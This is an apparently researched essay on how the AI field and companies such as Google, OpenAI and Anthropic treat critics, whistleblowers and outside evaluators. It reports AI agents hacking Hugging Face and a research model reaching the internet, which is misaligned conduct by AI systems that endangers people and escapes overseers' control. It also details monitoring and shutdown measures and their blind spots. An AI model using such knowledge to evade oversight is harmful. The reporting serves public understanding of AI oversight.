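Engineers have a different complaint about critics of present harms. A demand for justice or inclusion may be right, they argue, but it does not specify what to change in the code. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument.

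A lending example shows what engineers can and cannot do with such a demand. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 people in group A and 40 in group B would repay it. A perfectly accurate model approves exactly those people, so it makes no errors in either group but approves group A more often. A model that approves 50 people from each group treats the groups equally in another sense, but it must turn away at least ten people in group A who would have repaid and lend to at least ten in group B who will not. Engineers can build either model, but they cannot use mathematics to decide which is fairer. Nor can they use it to explain why fewer people in group B are able to repay, which may be what the critic wanted to discuss.

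Machine learning researchers took up the part of this problem that they could calculate. Tao and Varshney describe a research programme that defines fairness mathematically, checks existing systems against the definitions and adjusts the systems to meet them. For *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 technologists and found that some people doing ethics work had turned to numbers, automation and scholarly authority to make it seem legitimate.

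The scoping argument is fair advice for someone who wants an engineer's help, but it is a poor reason to dismiss the criticism, because many of the remedies are not engineering. For example, "Do not sell this to the police" is a clear instruction, and Amazon followed it for a time. Engineers could have made the same complaint about Bostrom's warnings before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turned some of them into research tasks. The field absorbed the parts it could measure from both kinds of criticism.

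The two groups of critics differed more in the allies they found outside the field. Wealthy donors funded those worried about loss of control, and several chief executives publicly agreed with them. Roytburg and Miller argue that these critics also shaped international policy, and that major reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias. The claim about bias is overstated, since the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* has a section on it.

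### How the safety community treats its own critics

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the community that spent years trying to interest machine learning researchers in misalignment forms and sustains its beliefs. They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They describe an imaginary student who joins a club that reads *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about AI, takes a job building language models and reads the forums' safety papers in the evenings. They argue that the community fuses moral conviction with claims to knowledge, and that its influence has persisted despite criticism.

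Ahmed and colleagues explain how someone could spend years in the community without meeting a serious opponent. Their account cannot show that the community's beliefs are wrong, because true ideas also spread through clubs and job offers. They chose not to examine other groups in depth, so they also cannot say whether this one is unusual. Someone posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers use. The post drew three comments, which addressed its formatting and lack of a clear main point but not its argument.

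Transformer's reporting gives more examples of insularity. In 2023 David Krueger, an academic who works on AI safety, listed the reasons researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at machine learning conferences, including that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with the established conferences. Other researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, to failed attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They warned that a small circle of authors who already expect dangerous AI may read too much into a model's behaviour.

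The alignment community has reasons to publish on its own forums. Academics long treated alignment as a fringe subject, and even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, which is slow for someone who expects superintelligence within a few years. The forums also host detailed disagreement, such as the dispute over whether RLHF did more harm than good, but most of the people arguing there already share the community's main assumptions.

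Some safety researchers have themselves named insularity among their community's mistakes, in interviews from 2023 and early 2024 collected in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). They also criticise one another's results, as Ren and colleagues did with safety benchmarks.

Alignment researchers seem to find it easier to admit weaknesses in their work than to invite outsiders to look for them. In Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine openly discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent check, and only one met his standard for transparency. A separate audit of eight papers found almost no structured accounts of what remained uncertain. Navaie did not apply the same tests to ordinary machine learning papers, so the results cannot show whether safety researchers do better or worse than their colleagues.

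## How do leading AI companies treat critics among their own staff and reviewers?

A scientific field can ignore its critics, but an employer can also fire them, decide which papers carry its name, and limit what people say after they leave. Much of the most influential work in machine learning now comes from company employees, so companies have this power over many of the people best placed to notice a danger. The clearest evidence of suppression comes from inside companies, and so does some of the best evidence that criticism changed a decision.

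### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In October 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who together led Google's ethical AI team, submitted a paper to the FAccT conference with the linguist Emily Bender and others. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) criticised large language models, which Google had recently built into its search engine. It made four main complaints:

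- Training large models uses a lot of energy. One estimate put the emissions from developing a single model at 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person.
- Text from the internet overrepresents young people and rich countries, and filtering can make this worse. One common filter removed any page containing one of about 400 words, which could also remove pages where gay and transgender people discuss their own lives.
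- Researchers were chasing benchmark scores that a model can raise by manipulating the form of language without understanding it.
- A model strings words together according to how often they occur together, like a "stochastic parrot", but readers assume that someone means what it says. This makes its errors persuasive and helps people who want to produce propaganda.

The paper advised researchers to weigh the costs before building a model and to use only as much data as they could document, but it did not call for a ban.

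In November, Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had said, and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions. She also sent colleagues an email criticising the company's record on diversity. On December 2, Google told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, citing that email. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

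Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" reached internal review a day before the deadline instead of two weeks before, and left out recent work on saving energy and reducing bias. Colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at short notice, and that its reviewers normally looked for trade secrets rather than missing references. Dean may have been right about the references, but conference reviewers are supposed to catch such gaps, and FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper.

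Ordering researchers to take their names off a paper is suppression, whether or not Gebru resigned. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" states that it is the work of seven authors, some of whom were required by their employer to remove their names. It lists four, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

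Google also began a wider review of "sensitive topics" in 2020. Reuters reported that December that researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on topics such as analyzing faces or classifying people by race or gender. In at least three cases, reviewers asked researchers not to show Google's technology in a negative light. A manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Their draft had warned that such systems could spread disinformation and unfair results, but the published version said the systems could promote accurate information and fairness.

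Google did not control the rest of the field. Thousands of papers have since cited "Stochastic Parrots", probably in part because of the publicity over Gebru's departure. Researchers also tested parts of it and gave reasons for rejecting one number. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, calculated that developing the model behind the 284-tonne figure had emitted about 3.2 tonnes. The original estimate was too high because it was based on a misunderstanding of how Google's engineers searched for the design. Language models have also proved difficult theorems since then, which is hard to explain if they only stitch familiar phrases together. The paper's complaints about bias and false confidence have held up better.

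Companies largely ignored the paper's practical advice. They trained far larger models, and some disclosed less about their data than before. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without giving details of how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Google's order affected one paper, but OpenAI's exit agreements could bar former employees from ever criticising the company. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign the agreements and never reveal that they had. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign when he left that April, although he expected this to cost him about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

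Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Piper then published company documents containing such terms and his signature. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI had released most former employees from the promise and told them they would keep their shares.

OpenAI's agreements are the clearest case of suppression in this history because they restricted criticism in advance, on any subject. OpenAI never carried out the threat, but former employees may still have stayed quiet to protect their savings. Nobody knows how many warnings the agreements prevented. OpenAI quickly reversed the policy once it became public, but by then it had used the terms for years.

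OpenAI neglected the work of its Superalignment team more than it silenced the team's members. The company set the team up in July 2023 to find a way to control superintelligence within four years, and promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. *Fortune* reported that the company repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work among other groups. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and he soon led similar research at Anthropic.

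In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six withheld their names. The group argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism about risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed.

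OpenAI dropped its ban on criticism and, in October 2024, published its policy on raising concerns. The Future of Life Institute noted in 2025 that no other leading developer had published its policy in full. But OpenAI did not promise to protect staff who made confidential information public, and two years later it fired three safety researchers in a dispute over what they had shared.

### The firings of autumn 2026

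Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI until about the start of October 2026. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the July break-in at the software company Hugging Face, one of the companies OpenAI's agents had hacked. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that OpenAI had let examine its records. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI down, and over a thousand employees of AI companies adopted the term in their July letter.

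The two sides disagree about almost everything else:

- Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property.
- Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.
- Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it.
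- OpenAI said that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that this went beyond their contact with an outside evaluator.

OpenAI said it fired three AI safety researchers over a "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). The company also gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations on outside evaluators and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

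Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, were set to delete automatically. That is a fair reason for an employer to worry, but no one can tell from deleted messages what was shared, so they support neither side's account.

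The dispute resembles earlier ones at Google, which accused Mitchell of mishandling files, and at OpenAI, which fired the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 after he shared a document with outsiders. He said he had removed anything sensitive from the document, and blamed his dismissal on a memo he had sent the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that the memo was the reason. Safety researchers often need to consult people outside their company, so they may break confidentiality rules more often than other staff. But a company could also overlook such breaches until an employee becomes troublesome. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how OpenAI treated staff who were equally careless but had not criticised it.

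According to Constantin, twenty House Democrats sent OpenAI a letter dated October 29 asking what the three had shared, with whom, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. The letter also cited a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

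OpenAI's own account supports the substance of that warning. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) acknowledged that the company's monitoring had not covered all training runs in which models used tools. If the *Times* was right, OpenAI did not act on a correct warning from its own staff until after the accident they had feared.

The firings could deter others, whatever OpenAI's reasons for them. Wang wrote that the remaining staff would conclude they could be fired next if they worked closely with outside safety groups. Nobody has measured whether this happened. Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR, but the company signed a new agreement with METR in November.

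### What OpenAI paused

After the break-ins, OpenAI changed some of the practices its critics had complained about. It announced on August 18 that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. It was also moving risky work into computing environments better isolated from the internet, a move it said had caused great cost and delay.

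OpenAI's new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company estimates that this takes about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the system should raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff must then pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Fortune also notes that the reasoning a model writes down does not always reflect its real aims, so monitors that rely on it can miss a problem.

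A second pause ran from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any leading reinforcement learning run. It said these documents should ideally become safety cases, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but called this "an aspirational north star".

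OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training is now offline and that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

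OpenAI gave up time and computing power to make these changes, which is evidence that it absorbs criticism. But its managers chose when to pause and when to resume, and most of the public record of what they fixed comes from the company. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until it had independent oversight, but according to the company's later account, the September pause had ended four weeks before they wrote. OpenAI also attributed its August pause to an accident and a test result rather than to critics' arguments.

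### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. METR tested something close to that claim in the autumn, when it reviewed Anthropic's August risk report.

Anthropic had invited such reviews before. In the first, METR (2025) saw both the full report and the public version, and judged that the redactions were justified on balance. METR also acknowledged that its methods would fail if a company tried to game the review. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage by one of its models, and expected the public version to be updated to match the second. In May, METR (2026) found that another report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research,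 and again reviewed a revised version. In both later cases, Anthropic improved its argument after METR pointed out gaps, but a better-argued report does not by itself make a model safer.

On October 20, METR published its review of the misalignment part of the August report. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This assessment partly undercuts the reason Anthropic gave in August for not pausing.

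Two more reviews followed on November 5. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that this research was moving about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier rate.

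Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for the second study, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Protecting that information serves safety and commercial interests equally well, and outsiders cannot tell how much each one mattered. But METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, reveal that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Google's researchers had no such freedom in 2020 and could neither publish under their own names nor see who had objected.

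Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. This moves the company's official position towards METR's without conceding that METR was right about July. Anthropic also allowed these reviews to appear while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, when bad publicity could have been expensive.

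### "Employee-like access"

In September, Altman promised outside evaluators at OpenAI "employee-like access". On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four organisations that would send staff to work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit, will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. It set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. These can be compared with the terms of METR's November study, which Bot Mutiny summarises.

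| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time on site | Just over eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff | Six weeks from early December |
| Payment | None, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment |
| What the company can remove | Any non-public information | OpenAI can request cuts to intellectual property and other non-public information |
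| What the evaluator can say about the cuts | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

OpenAI also approves each Transluce staff member and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce will see at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it may publish results only about released models. The public report will therefore leave out the systems that outsiders know least about. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take complaints directly to that committee.

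Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says they will study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo is allowed to explain the limits of its work publicly, which it considers essential to the arrangement.

Critics said none of this matched what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That rule could stop employees from reporting problems without their managers knowing,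 and those are the employees an evaluator most needs to hear from. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but he thinks the company appears to be retreating from Altman's pledge. The evaluators also have an awkward incentive, because Transluce may be writing a critical report about OpenAI while negotiating with it for better access. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 and have not settled the details.

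### Paying for academic critics

University researchers can publish without a company's permission, but many depend on company funding. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry, which had paid for academic research to cast doubt on the harm of smoking. The paper used CVs and other public information to trace the funding of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Slightly more than half of those whose funding it could trace had received money from a large technology company, as had 58 percent of those who had published on ethics or fairness.

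The study shows how common funding ties between companies and professors were, but not that they changed what anyone wrote. Only a few dozen of the professors had written ethics papers, and all four departments are among the most prominent in North America, where companies are most likely to offer money. Some professors' funding could not be traced. A company might also fund a critic because it wants the problem solved.

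A better test would compare the conclusions of researchers with and without such funding. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero did this for tobacco in 1998, using 106 review articles about passive smoking. Thirty-nine concluded that it was not harmful, and 29 of those had authors with ties to the tobacco industry. Abdalla and Abdalla made no such comparison for AI, so their tobacco analogy is a reason to investigate further. Even this kind of comparison would miss academics whom funding had steered towards other subjects.

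### Legal protection and outside audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives legal protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents at developers of the largest models. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

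The law also covers disputes like the one that followed OpenAI's firings. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons. But the law protects only reports about certain dangers, made to certain recipients. It doesn't protect reports to journalists or to researchers at outside nonprofits such as Redwood. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so a warning about biased training data, like the one in "Stochastic Parrots", would not qualify.

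Audits might make the public less dependent on employees willing to risk their jobs. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The agreement carries out the voluntary accord the companies signed at the White House in September.

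Letting a company hire its own auditor has failed elsewhere. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under this system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air; the true figure was 59 percent. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of who chose the auditor.

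Auditing AI will also be harder than measuring smoke, because there is no agreed safe level of misalignment. Under the White House timetable, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028.
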